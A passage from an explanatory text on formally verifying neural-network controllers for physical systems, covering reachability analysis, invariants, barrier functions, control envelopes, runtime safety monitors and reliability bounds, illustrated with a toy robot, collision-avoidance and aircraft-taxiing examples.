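Small errors can grow quickly in this loop. Take the original robot, which sets its velocity directly, and let it start anywhere between 9 and 10 metres. Assume that the verifier finds the exact range of velocities in every cycle. For eight cycles the velocity is always −2 and the calculated positions are exact. Then the robot comes within 2 metres of the wall:

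| Cycle | Velocity during the cycle | Calculated position afterwards | True position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 9 | −2 to −1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 10 | −1.5 to 0 | −0.75 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |

After ten cycles, the calculated set includes positions behind the wall. The calculation does not record which velocity belongs to which position, so it combines position 0 with velocity −1.5, which the network sets only at 1.5 metres. Each later cycle starts from a set that is already too large.

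The remedies are the same as for a single network. One is to keep the formula for the next position, here 0.5 · p, which gives the true range. For complicated plants, tools do this by storing sets as Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error margin, or as related shapes called polynomial zonotopes. The other remedy is to split the starting region into small pieces.

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Their analysis covers every instant of the flight, whereas Bak and Tran checked the distance once a second. It also includes the one-cycle delay between a measurement and the time the resulting advisory takes effect.

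Clavière and colleagues represent each set as a box of positions and headings together with one advisory. If the network could give several advisories within a box, the calculation continues separately for each. With five advisories and 20 one-second cycles, this could produce 5^20, or about 95 trillion, boxes. They therefore merge the closest boxes with the same advisory whenever there are more than five boxes. This limits the computing time but makes the boxes larger and the result less precise.

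The two aircraft fly at the same height, the drone at 700 feet per second and the intruder in a straight line at 600. The intruder first appears 8,000 feet away, in any direction and with any heading that brings it closer. Clavière and colleagues divided these starting states into 198,764 boxes. If the proof failed for a box, they split it into eight smaller boxes and tried again, splitting at most twice. After 12 days on 24 processor cores, they had a proof for 90.3% of the starting states. For the rest, they found neither a proof nor a collision. When the intruder came from the front left or front right, the proved share was about 75%.

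For the proved states, the guarantee covers the whole encounter, because it lasts until the intruder is again more than 8,000 feet away. A time limit matters less for a task that ends than for a cooling plant that runs all year. The fixed speeds are a bigger restriction. Dividing each aircraft's speed range into ten slices would multiply the number of boxes by 100, and at the same rate the 12-day verification would take more than three years.

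### How far the reachability tools get

Developers of such tools compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which involved four tools and 12 closed-loop benchmarks. At least half of the benchmarks have controllers that learned to imitate an expert. The table shows a selection, with the time each tool took to reach its answer.

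| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Steering a small vehicle to a target | 10 s | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | proved, 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
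| Airplane | 2 s | violation, 7 s | violation, 6 s | violation, 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

The networks are small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most 12 inputs, and the starting regions are often small too. The vehicle in the second row starts within a square 0.05 units wide, about 10 units from its target. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after shrinking the starting region to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions. CROWN-Reach covered the full region by splitting it into 1,024 pieces.

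The set of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The clearest progress was in speed. In 2025, JuliaReach needed 40 minutes for the double pendulum.

The spacecraft problem is still open. The spacecraft behaves well in simulation, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft.

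Frequent decisions also make a proof harder. In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart balances a pole and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, compared with 50 decisions in the cruise-control benchmark. CORA found a proof only for a starting region 40% as wide in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that this conflicts with ordinary control engineering, where faster updates usually improve a controller. Each extra step adds approximation error, so the region existing methods can prove safe shrinks as the controller gets faster.

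The cycle time can change whether a controller meets its target. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its target when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a run that misses the target under that assumption. An engineer who uses such a proof in a safety case therefore has to show that the real machine has the same cycle time as the model.

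Set-based training also makes closed-loop proofs much faster. For one navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds with an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained this way.

### Invariants and the robot's proof

A reachability calculation can cover unlimited time if the set of reachable states stops growing. One method is to divide all states into cells and work out, for each cell, which cells the system can be in one step later. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues do this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They replace the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, then follow the links between cells until no new cell appears. The cells found by then contain every state that the modelled aircraft can ever reach.

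With one-metre cells, the robot moves one cell closer to the wall from any cell beyond 2 metres. From the cell between 1 and 2 metres, it moves into the last cell and stays there, so no link leads behind the wall.

A set of states that the system never leaves is an *invariant*. For the robot, the range from 0 to 10 metres is an invariant, and the proof needs no cells at all. It uses the two facts about the network f that already hold for every p from 0 to 10:

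p + 0.5 · f(p) ≥ 0

f(p) ≤ 0

The proof is by induction. It shows that p lies between 0 and 10 at the start and that each cycle keeps p in that range.

1. **Start.** The robot starts between 0 and 10 metres from the wall.
2. **Next reading.** Suppose p is between 0 and 10 at some reading. By the first fact, the next reading is at least 0. By the second, it is no greater than p, so it is at most 10. Both facts therefore apply again in the next cycle.
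3. **Between readings.** The velocity is constant within a cycle, so after τ seconds the robot is at p + τ · f(p). This lies between the two readings, neither of which is below 0.

The robot therefore never passes the wall, however long it drives. The second fact is needed even though backing away from a wall seems harmless. If the network made the robot back away at 10 metres, the robot would reach distances the verifier never checked, where the network might do anything.

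The robot with momentum needs a different invariant, because it can be in front of the wall and still be moving too fast to stop in time. If s is its speed towards the wall, its stopping distance is s²/2, so the invariant is p ≥ s²/2. This condition is false when the robot is 1 metre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, because it needs 2 metres to stop.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

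A *barrier function* describes an invariant with a single formula. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x, so that the safe side of the boundary has values of zero or less and the unsafe states have positive values. With plant f and controller κ, as before, three conditions have to hold:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ 0

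Together they rule out an unsafe state at any reading, by the same induction as for the robot. When the controller reacts continuously, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and the third condition becomes

∇B(x) · f(x, κ(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The gradient ∇B lists how fast B rises in each direction. The condition requires B to be falling whenever the state is on the boundary, so the state can't cross it.

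For the original robot, B(p) = p · (p − 10) works. It is zero or negative from 0 to 10 metres and positive behind the wall, and the two facts from the induction proof show that it meets the third condition. For the robot with momentum, B = s²/2 − p is positive when the stopping distance exceeds the distance left.

A *Lyapunov function* V shows that the system settles at a target state x*:

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

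V(f(x, κ(x))) < V(x) for every x other than x*

For the robot, V(p) = p does this with the wall as the target, because the next position is always closer until the robot arrives. This also rules out a robot that never moves, which the safety property allows. Settling doesn't imply safety, though, because with V = |p|, a jump from 1 metre in front of the wall to half a metre behind it counts as progress.

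For a complicated plant, nobody may be able to write B down, so researchers train a second network as a candidate. The loss function penalises every sampled state that breaks one of the conditions. Training only makes the conditions likely to hold, so a verifier then searches all states for violations, and any it finds are added to the training data.

Suppose training produces the candidate B(p) = (p − 0.2) · (p − 10) for the robot, which puts the boundary 20 centimetres in front of the wall. The verifier could return the counterexample p = 0.3, where B is negative but the robot's next position is 0.15, where B is positive. The candidate fails even though the robot is safe, so a failed search for a barrier function is not evidence of danger.

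The check is harder than an ordinary query about the controller because the formula contains the controller, the plant and the barrier function together. In continuous time, the formula also multiplies the barrier function's gradient by the law of motion, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer surveyed attempts at this check in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Some of the continuous-time work skipped the verification, and the rest verified only single-layer linear controllers. They quote an earlier verdict that "scalable verification for learned certificate functions remains an open problem".

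Verifiers have improved since. The drone-stability benchmark that α,β-CROWN solved is a problem of the Lyapunov kind, but its network is tiny.

### Control envelopes

A *control envelope* is a rule that gives every action known to be safe in each state and leaves the choice among them open. For the robot with momentum, the envelope could be:

- Braking is always allowed.
- Holding the speed is allowed if p − 0.5 · s ≥ s²/2.

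The second line requires the robot to have enough stopping distance left after another cycle at the same speed. At 3 metres and 2 metres per second, the robot may hold its speed, because 2 metres would remain and it needs 2 to stop. At 2 metres and the same speed, the envelope rules out holding, which was the decision that led to the crash. Braking preserves the invariant p ≥ s²/2 because it reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount.

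The advantage is that an expert can prove the envelope safe without knowing anything about the network. Teuber and colleagues write this proof in *differential dynamic logic*, a language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The statement about the envelope has the form

Init → [(envelope ; plant)*] Safe

The semicolon means "followed by", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". In words, if the system starts in a permitted state, it is safe after any number of cycles, whichever allowed action the controller picks each time. The plant may stop at any moment within a cycle, so the statement also covers the time between decisions. Experts prove it in KeYmaera X using an invariant, Inv.

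The next step turns the envelope into a condition on a single decision. A method called ModelPlex derives a formula, Monitor(x, u), which guarantees that the envelope allows action u in state x. VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues introduce, connects this formula to the network g by a theorem. Assume that the statement about the envelope holds with invariant Inv. Then:

if Inv(x) → Monitor(x, g(x)) for every state x,

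then Init → [(g ; plant)*] Safe

If the network chooses an allowed action in every state that satisfies the invariant, the closed loop with the network has the same safety guarantee as the envelope, with no time limit. The condition covers one decision at a time, so a network verifier can check it without simulating the plant.

The proof is again an induction. The invariant holds at the start. If it holds at some decision, the network's action satisfies Monitor, so the envelope allows that action. The envelope's proof then shows that the state is safe during the motion that follows and that the invariant holds again at the next decision. For the original robot, Inv is 0 ≤ p ≤ 10 and Monitor is −2p ≤ v ≤ 0. The theorem's condition is the pair of facts from the robot's induction proof.

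This division of labour suits a safety case because retraining the network does not affect the expert's proof, so engineers only have to repeat the network check. However, the envelope can be stricter than necessary. The robot's envelope forbids backing away, so a network that makes the robot back away at 5 metres fails the check even though the robot is in no danger.

**Cruise control.** In the first example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap, r the rate at which it changes (negative when the gap is closing), b the strongest braking and T the longest time between decisions. The invariant is that the car can still stop closing the gap in time:

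d > 0 and 2b · d ≥ r²

If the network changes r at a rate a, the main part of the monitor condition is

2b · (d + T · r + ½ · T² · a) > (r + T · a)²

so the invariant must still hold at the end of the cycle. Another part covers a gap that closes and opens again within one cycle. A check at the two ends alone would miss that collision.

Because these conditions contain squares, Teuber and colleagues wrote NCubeV, a tool that Prebet and colleagues later used for the highway networks. It encloses each curve between straight lines and sends the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns exist only because of the straight-line approximation. An exact solver filters these out, which is manageable because the network is linear around each counterexample.

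The cruise-control networks were trained by reinforcement learning, and the larger one has four hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. NCubeV found that this network chose an unsafe action in about 3% of states, and simulations confirmed that this causes crashes. In one crash, the network made a mistake near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, in the model's units. With b = 100, the car needs a gap of 3.1 to brake from that speed, so it could still have avoided the collision. One more 0.1-second cycle at the same speed leaves a gap of only 2.5, which is too short to brake.

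The researchers then retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. After that, NCubeV proved it safe for unlimited time everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over. The check took 70 to 124 seconds with the three settings that use straight-line bounds.

Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on the larger network. Three produced no result, and the fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove that 0.009% of the states stay safe for 0.1 seconds. The comparison favours NCubeV, because the researchers chose a problem with a known envelope, and reachability tools are meant for plants without one.

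The harder test was vertical collision avoidance, which used a set of supervised networks trained to copy a table of climb and descent advisories. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. The envelope came from earlier research on the aircraft system itself. Teuber and colleagues checked encounters with an intruder in level flight, for every height difference up to 8,000 feet and every vertical speed of the controlled aircraft up to 100 feet per second.

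| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Unsafe regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
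| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

Only two of the eight networks passed. In one of the failures, the aircraft is already following an advisory to climb when the network switches to an advisory to descend. Six seconds later there is a near mid-air collision, which a better advisory would have prevented.

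The two proofs have gaps as well. They leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", so they don't show that the network raises an alarm when it should. They also assume that the intruder flies level. When the researchers let it climb or descend, they found near mid-air collisions with those two networks too. A safety case could therefore use these proofs only with separate evidence about missed alarms and intruders that change height.

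The whole analysis took about 28 hours on a laptop processor, so computing time isn't the main obstacle. An expert has to supply a proven envelope for each plant, and the network then has to obey it everywhere. Teuber and colleagues say a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time is holding back further case studies.

### When the plant is partly random

The methods so far give a yes-or-no answer, and one unsafe sequence of events, however unlikely, makes the answer no. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the verifier found unsafe decisions in large parts of the input space. These decisions lead to a crash only under particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces. A safety case for such a system may need to show how likely a crash is.

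Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate an upper limit on that probability. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.) They divide the states into cells, and a network verifier finds the set A(c) of actions that the network could choose somewhere in cell c. The plant responds to an action a with one of several outcomes i, each with a known probability p_i. The limit P(c) on the chance of an accident from cell c is then

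P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ p_i · max P(c′)

where the second maximum covers all cells c′ that the system could land in after outcome i. Cells that contain an unsafe state have P = 1. Both maxima assume the worst case, so the true probability can't be higher. Large cells make the limit needlessly pessimistic, so the method uses small cells only where the network switches between actions or where the risk changes quickly.

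The example is a similar set of vertical collision-avoidance networks. To allow for pilot error, the aircraft in the model accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after any advisory other than "clear of conflict". Finding the possible advisories for every cell took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours if all the cells had been equally small. Like input splitting in a verifier, the method suits only controllers with few inputs.

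Randomness also makes a time limit necessary again. Suppose the robot's wheels slip in 1% of cycles, carrying it three times as far as intended. Within 2 metres of the wall, the robot normally covers half the remaining distance in each cycle, so a slip there always takes it past the wall. The chance of a slip is about 10% over ten cycles and approaches 100% if the robot keeps going. A safety case for such a robot has to include the length of each drive and evidence for the 1% slip rate.

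## What if the real plant departs from the model?

Every closed-loop proof shows that the system is safe if the plant obeys the equations, disturbances stay within their limits, the controller acts on time and the system stays in its operating region. When one of these conditions fails, an accident can happen even though the network and the proof are both correct.

| Condition | What the robot's proof assumes | Departure | Result |
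|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | The robot travels half a metre per cycle for every metre per second of velocity. | At 1 metre, the wheels slip and carry the robot three times as far. | It ends half a metre past the wall. |
| Disturbances | Nothing else moves the robot. | The floor slopes, and the robot rolls an extra centimetre towards the wall in every cycle. | From 25 centimetres, it passes the wall in the fourth cycle. |
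| Timing | Each cycle lasts 0.5 seconds. | A cycle overruns to 1.5 seconds while the robot is at 2 metres, moving at 2 metres per second. | It travels 3 metres and ends 1 metre past the wall. |
| Operating region | The robot starts within 10 metres of the wall. | It starts at 12 metres. | It is safe only because this network happens to set −2 there too. A retrained one might not. |

Engineers can sometimes replace a condition with a weaker one that is easier to support. If a cycle lasts T seconds, the robot's next position is p · (1 − T) within 2 metres of the wall and p − 2T beyond that. Neither is negative if T is at most 1, so the same network is safe with any cycle up to one second, even if the length varies. Engineers then need to show only that no cycle lasts longer than a second, which is much easier than showing that every cycle lasts exactly half a second.

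The slope is a harder problem because this network never makes the robot back away. At the wall, the network can only output zero while the robot keeps rolling. Subtracting a margin from the sensor reading only delays the collision. The robot needs a brake that holds it in place, or the safety case has to exclude sloping floors.

### Evidence that the model covers the plant

One way to make a model easier to defend is to build a bounded disturbance into it. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, do this for a car driving towards a fixed obstacle. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical systems under computer control.) Their model adds an unknown acceleration d, which can take any value between two limits, to whatever the controller commands. If the brakes deliver B and the speed is v, the distance to the obstacle must stay above

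v² / (2 · (B − d_max))

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop without a disturbance. If a downhill road can reduce its deceleration by up to 1 metre per second squared, it must allow 50 metres. The proof covers every sequence of disturbances within the limits, including unlikely ones. Fulton and Platzer do not consider it safe to ignore a disturbance that occurs only 5% of the time, because it may still occur during a long drive.

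The limit on d is then a claim about the real car, and engineers can check it against recordings. ModelPlex, the tool that derives monitor conditions from a proof, can also derive a formula for the whole model, including the physics. The formula checks whether the model allows the system to get from one measurement to the next. For example, the model lets the robot with the looser limit travel at most 0.6 metres per cycle for every metre per second of velocity. If the robot measures 6 metres and sets its velocity to −2 metres per second, the next reading must lie between 4.8 and 6 metres. A reading of 4.5 would show that the model doesn't cover how the robot moves.

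If 3,000 recorded cycles all fit the model, the 3/n rule puts the share of cycles that don't fit below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the recordings resemble real use. Ordinary drives rarely include bad conditions, so testing the assumptions directly is more useful, for example with a wet floor, a heavy load, a nearly empty battery or a computer that is busy with other work.

Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues found this kind of gap while developing a network to steer a US Army off-road vehicle from one waypoint to the next (*Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*). The network learned by trial and error in a simple simulator, where it reached more than 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. It did much worse on the real vehicle, whose controls were less responsive and less accurate than the simulated ones.

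In one project, researchers retrained a neural-network controller in a simulator calibrated to the vehicle, and it then drove well. But their formal model still treated the vehicle as a point that could change its steering instantly, which no real vehicle can do. The proof had taken several person-months and was still correct for that model, but it did not cover the real vehicle. The runtime monitor derived from the model worked in the simple simulator but did not apply to the real vehicle either.

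### An aircraft that steers by camera

The model is harder to support when the controller has to estimate the state from images. The standard example is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. From the image of a camera on the right wing, it estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, p, and the angle between its heading and the centreline, θ. A handwritten formula then sets the steering angle:

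φ = −0.74 · p − 0.44 · θ

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The study's testers ran the network in 30-second simulations. At first they didn't know which images Boeing had trained it on, so they could not simply repeat the training conditions.

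In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with the image generator mentioned earlier, which made a closed-loop proof possible. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centreline, which is a much weaker property than Boeing's requirement. The proof assumes a constant speed of 5 metres per second and one steering decision per second.

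ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues varied the timing and measured how much of the state space they could still prove safe:

| Steering decisions | Share proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The decline comes from the approximation errors described earlier, not from the steering. The figure for continuous steering is weaker than it looks, because for about 80% of the cells the verifiers could not determine whether the linear formula approximating the network was accurate enough. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also note that real systems match neither case, because their timing fluctuates slightly.

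TaxiNet's estimates are often wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the runway into five position bands and the headings into three. On 11,108 images, the network picked the right position band 62% of the time and the right heading 70% of the time. In 93% of the position errors, it picked a neighbouring band. But it picked the middle band for 151 of 629 images from one of the outermost bands, and that estimate won't make the aircraft steer back to the centreline.

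Errors also depend on the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives counts for an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. In bright conditions, the network was right for 964 images and reported one particular wrong heading for 44. In the dark, the counts were 499 and 621. A model built from the bright images would greatly underestimate this error in the dark. In *SAVER* (2024), an aircraft that started 5 metres off the centreline had 100 metres to get within 1 metre of it, with a required probability of 90%. It did not meet this requirement when there was random noise on every pixel.

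Better verification doesn't solve this problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025) reports a tighter estimate of where the taxiing aircraft could end up, compared with an older method whose region was 175% larger. But the result still applies only to generated images.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes an image generator that takes physical quantities such as lighting as inputs, instead of the random numbers used by earlier generators. Engineers can therefore state which conditions a proof covers and include them in the operating region. On held-out images of the runway, the generator was more accurate than the earlier ones and had far fewer weights.

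They also verified a car that brakes for an obstacle using its camera. With an older greyscale image generator standing in for the camera, they settled all 10,000 regions of starting distance and speed, 6,536 as safe and 3,464 as unsafe. Most of the unsafe regions are probably not the network's fault, because by the benchmark's braking figures, even full braking from the first moment can't prevent a collision from about 32% of the starting area. However, the older generator's images are poor, scoring 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's, where 1 means identical. Their own colour generator scores 0.823, but with it they have settled just over 80% of the regions so far. All the images come from a simulator, and "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

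Engineers can at least use statistics to estimate how likely a model is to still apply in a new place. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the camera's errors with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. A model checker calculates the highest chance of an accident across these ranges. The engineers then record runs in the new environment and calculate how likely the true error rates there are to lie inside the ranges. The result might be 95% confidence that the model still applies and, if it does, at least a 99% chance of a safe run.

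Allowing a wider range of slip rates makes the model of the robot more believable but the safety guarantee weaker. Suppose the engineers record 300 cycles on a new floor and see three slips. Starting with no prior opinion, they can be about 85% confident that the slip rate is below 2%, and 99.8% confident that it is below 4%. But the chance of at least one slip in ten cycles is up to 18% with the 2% limit and up to 34% with the 4% limit. Peper and colleagues tried their method only on a synthetic task and a toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill, so it's unclear how well it works with a real aircraft camera.

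### Checking the system while it runs

Engineers can't show in advance that every assumption will always hold, but a program can check many of them during operation. The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one and a rule for switching between them. With a neural network as the complex controller, each cycle goes like this:

1. A monitor on the plant compares the new reading with what the model allows after the previous reading and action. It also checks that the state is inside the operating region.
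2. The network reads the state and proposes an action.
3. A monitor on the network's decisions checks whether the control envelope allows that action in that state.
4. If both checks pass, the switch sends the network's action to the plant. If either fails, it sends the fallback controller's action.
5. When both checks pass again, the switch can return control to the network.

The decision monitor uses the same formula that VerSAILLE gives to a network verifier, but it evaluates the formula for one state and one action at a time instead of proving that the network satisfies it in every state. Kopylov and colleagues describe the computation required as negligible, since the formula consists of a few inequalities.

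For the robot with momentum, the monitor accepts the first decision to hold speed but rejects the second, made 2 metres from the wall. The fallback then brakes, and the robot stops exactly at the wall.

Neither monitor would protect against the 1.5-second overrun, because the velocity of −2 was correct at 2 metres and neither monitor runs again until the next cycle. Protecting against it takes a *watchdog*, an independent timer that stops the robot when no new command arrives. If the watchdog triggers after 0.6 seconds and the robot stops at once, the robot is still 80 centimetres from the wall.

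A *shield* applies the envelope before the controller decides instead of after, so the controller can choose only allowed actions. Fulton and Platzer use a shield for a controller that is still learning by trial and error. When the plant monitor finds that the physics no longer fits the model, their algorithm permits every action, because the list of safe actions came from the model. A refined version rewards the controller for returning to states where the model fits, which worked quickly in experiments but has no guarantee. A frozen network can't learn to return to those states, so it needs a fallback that depends as little as possible on the model, such as full braking.

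Some monitors predict further ahead. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, trained a small network on 100 recorded expert drives to steer a wheeled robot through a left turn. They then added obstacles that were absent during training. Every 0.2 seconds, a reachability tool calculated where the network could take the robot in the next few steps. If that region touched an obstacle, a simple controller took over and steered the robot around it. In simulation, the robot avoided both single and multiple obstacles.

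*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses the same idea for barrier functions that are too hard to verify everywhere. Its monitor verifies the function only in the region the system could reach soon, and it needs no access to the controller. If the monitor takes a reading every ε seconds and the system needs h seconds to reach safety, each check has to cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε. The robot with momentum needs 2 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second, so with a reading every half second, the monitor would have to check 3 seconds ahead and finish within half a second.

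### What now needs a proof

With this design, the safety case no longer needs any proof about the network. Kopylov and colleagues point out that the network can be untrustworthy, since the monitor replaces any unsafe action. Retraining the network doesn't require revisiting the safety argument. A proof about the network is still useful because it shows how rarely the monitor will have to replace an action.

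The engineers have three other things to prove, one of which is that the monitor never passes an unsafe action. ModelPlex derives the monitor's formula and a proof of this, but the proof again assumes that the model matches the real plant.

They also have to account for the switching time. If the fallback for the robot with momentum needs another half second to take over, the envelope's rule for holding the speed must change from p − 0.5 · s ≥ s²/2 to p − s ≥ s²/2. At 2 metres per second, the monitor then has to step in at any distance below 4 metres instead of 3, and each extra tenth of a second adds 20 centimetres to that distance.

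Finally, the fallback must be safe from every state in which the switch can happen. Kopylov and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that every safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and that a safe action exists in every safe state short of the waypoint. If the second theorem were false, the monitor could reject the network's action with no safe action to replace it. Yang and colleagues assume that their fallback is safe, and acknowledge that it could take the robot into states from which the network can't recover.

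### How much does a monitor improve reliability?

When Littlewood and Rushby studied this question, they had in mind the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the system's two channels can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and had to work in at least 999 of every 1,000 emergencies. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design faults.

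For two complex channels, it would be wrong to multiply the failure probabilities, because some situations are difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use a different number for the simple channel. Let p_A be the probability that channel A, the complex one, fails in a random emergency, and p_B the probability that channel B has any design fault. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because a design fault is a permanent property of channel B, so A's failure in one emergency gives no information about whether B has a fault, as long as p_A and p_B are known. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

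A controller with a monitor works differently, because the monitor can't do the controller's job. It can only raise an alarm, and another part of the system has to respond. For this case, the limit is

failure rate ≤ M + F × P

F is the rate at which the controller violates the safety property, and P is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation. M is the rate of failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. The formula assumes that the response to the alarm is safe and that an assessor's doubts about F and P are independent. The monitored property should come directly from the safety case, because mistakes are often in the requirements for a single component.

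Take the faulty robot network that drives into the wall in one of 2,200 drives, so F is about 0.00045 per drive. Let P be 0.001, and suppose that the distance sensor fails dangerously in one drive in 100,000. The limit is then

0.00001 + 0.00045 × 0.001 = 0.00001045

or about one failure in 96,000 drives, compared with one in 2,200 without the monitor. The shared sensor accounts for 96% of the remaining risk. A better proof of the monitor would hardly change the result, but a second, different sensor could.

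The values of F and P are uncertain too. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) propose a way to handle this for two-channel systems in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarize the method as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If an assessor is 95% sure that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% sure that p_B is, the assessor can be 85% sure that their product is below one in 100 million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

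### What a monitor costs and what it misses

Monitors also trigger the fallback when there is no danger. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the fallback was in control 27% of the time when the tool looked 10 steps ahead and 32% when it looked 30 steps ahead, and the drive took about 89 seconds instead of 78. Looking further ahead also takes longer to calculate, and with 15 steps the calculation took 0.26 seconds, more than the 0.2 seconds available. Kopylov and colleagues' first definition of a safe state was too strict and ruled out too many of the waypoints the vehicle's route planner produced, so they had to relax it and prove everything again.

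An unnecessary intervention can be dangerous. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main cockpit displays went blank. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection, so it triggered an automatic reset. But the aircraft was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked as designed. The fault was in its model of what an aircraft can do, which did not cover this kind of emergency.

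Faults that affect the controller and the monitor together are harder to detect. If the sensor always reads 10 centimetres too far, as described earlier, its readings still shrink exactly as the model predicts, so the plant monitor detects no fault. The network's velocities also satisfy the envelope for the distances it reads, so the decision monitor passes them and the robot hits the wall. A looser model can make this worse. With the limit of 0.6 metres, any reading between 4.8 and 6 metres counts as normal in the earlier example, so a sensor frozen at 6 metres also passes.

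Two components can share a mistaken assumption as well as a sensor. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks had run empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

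Some systems have no safe state to switch to. A reactor can shut down and the robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. A monitor there can block a wrong action but can't supply the right one, so another system has to be ready to take over. Littlewood and Rushby consider monitors useful on aircraft because aircraft often already carry backup systems in case hardware fails. If the only backup is another complex controller, it needs the same kind of safety argument that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary for the network.

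## Does the proof cover the program that actually runs?

A network verifier analyzes a formula over real numbers, but the installed controller is a program that rounds its results, runs on a particular chip and gets its inputs from other software. The controller can therefore differ from its model, just as the plant can differ from its model in the previous section. The verifier is also a program, so it can contain bugs that make it differ from its mathematical description.

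### Rounding on a real chip

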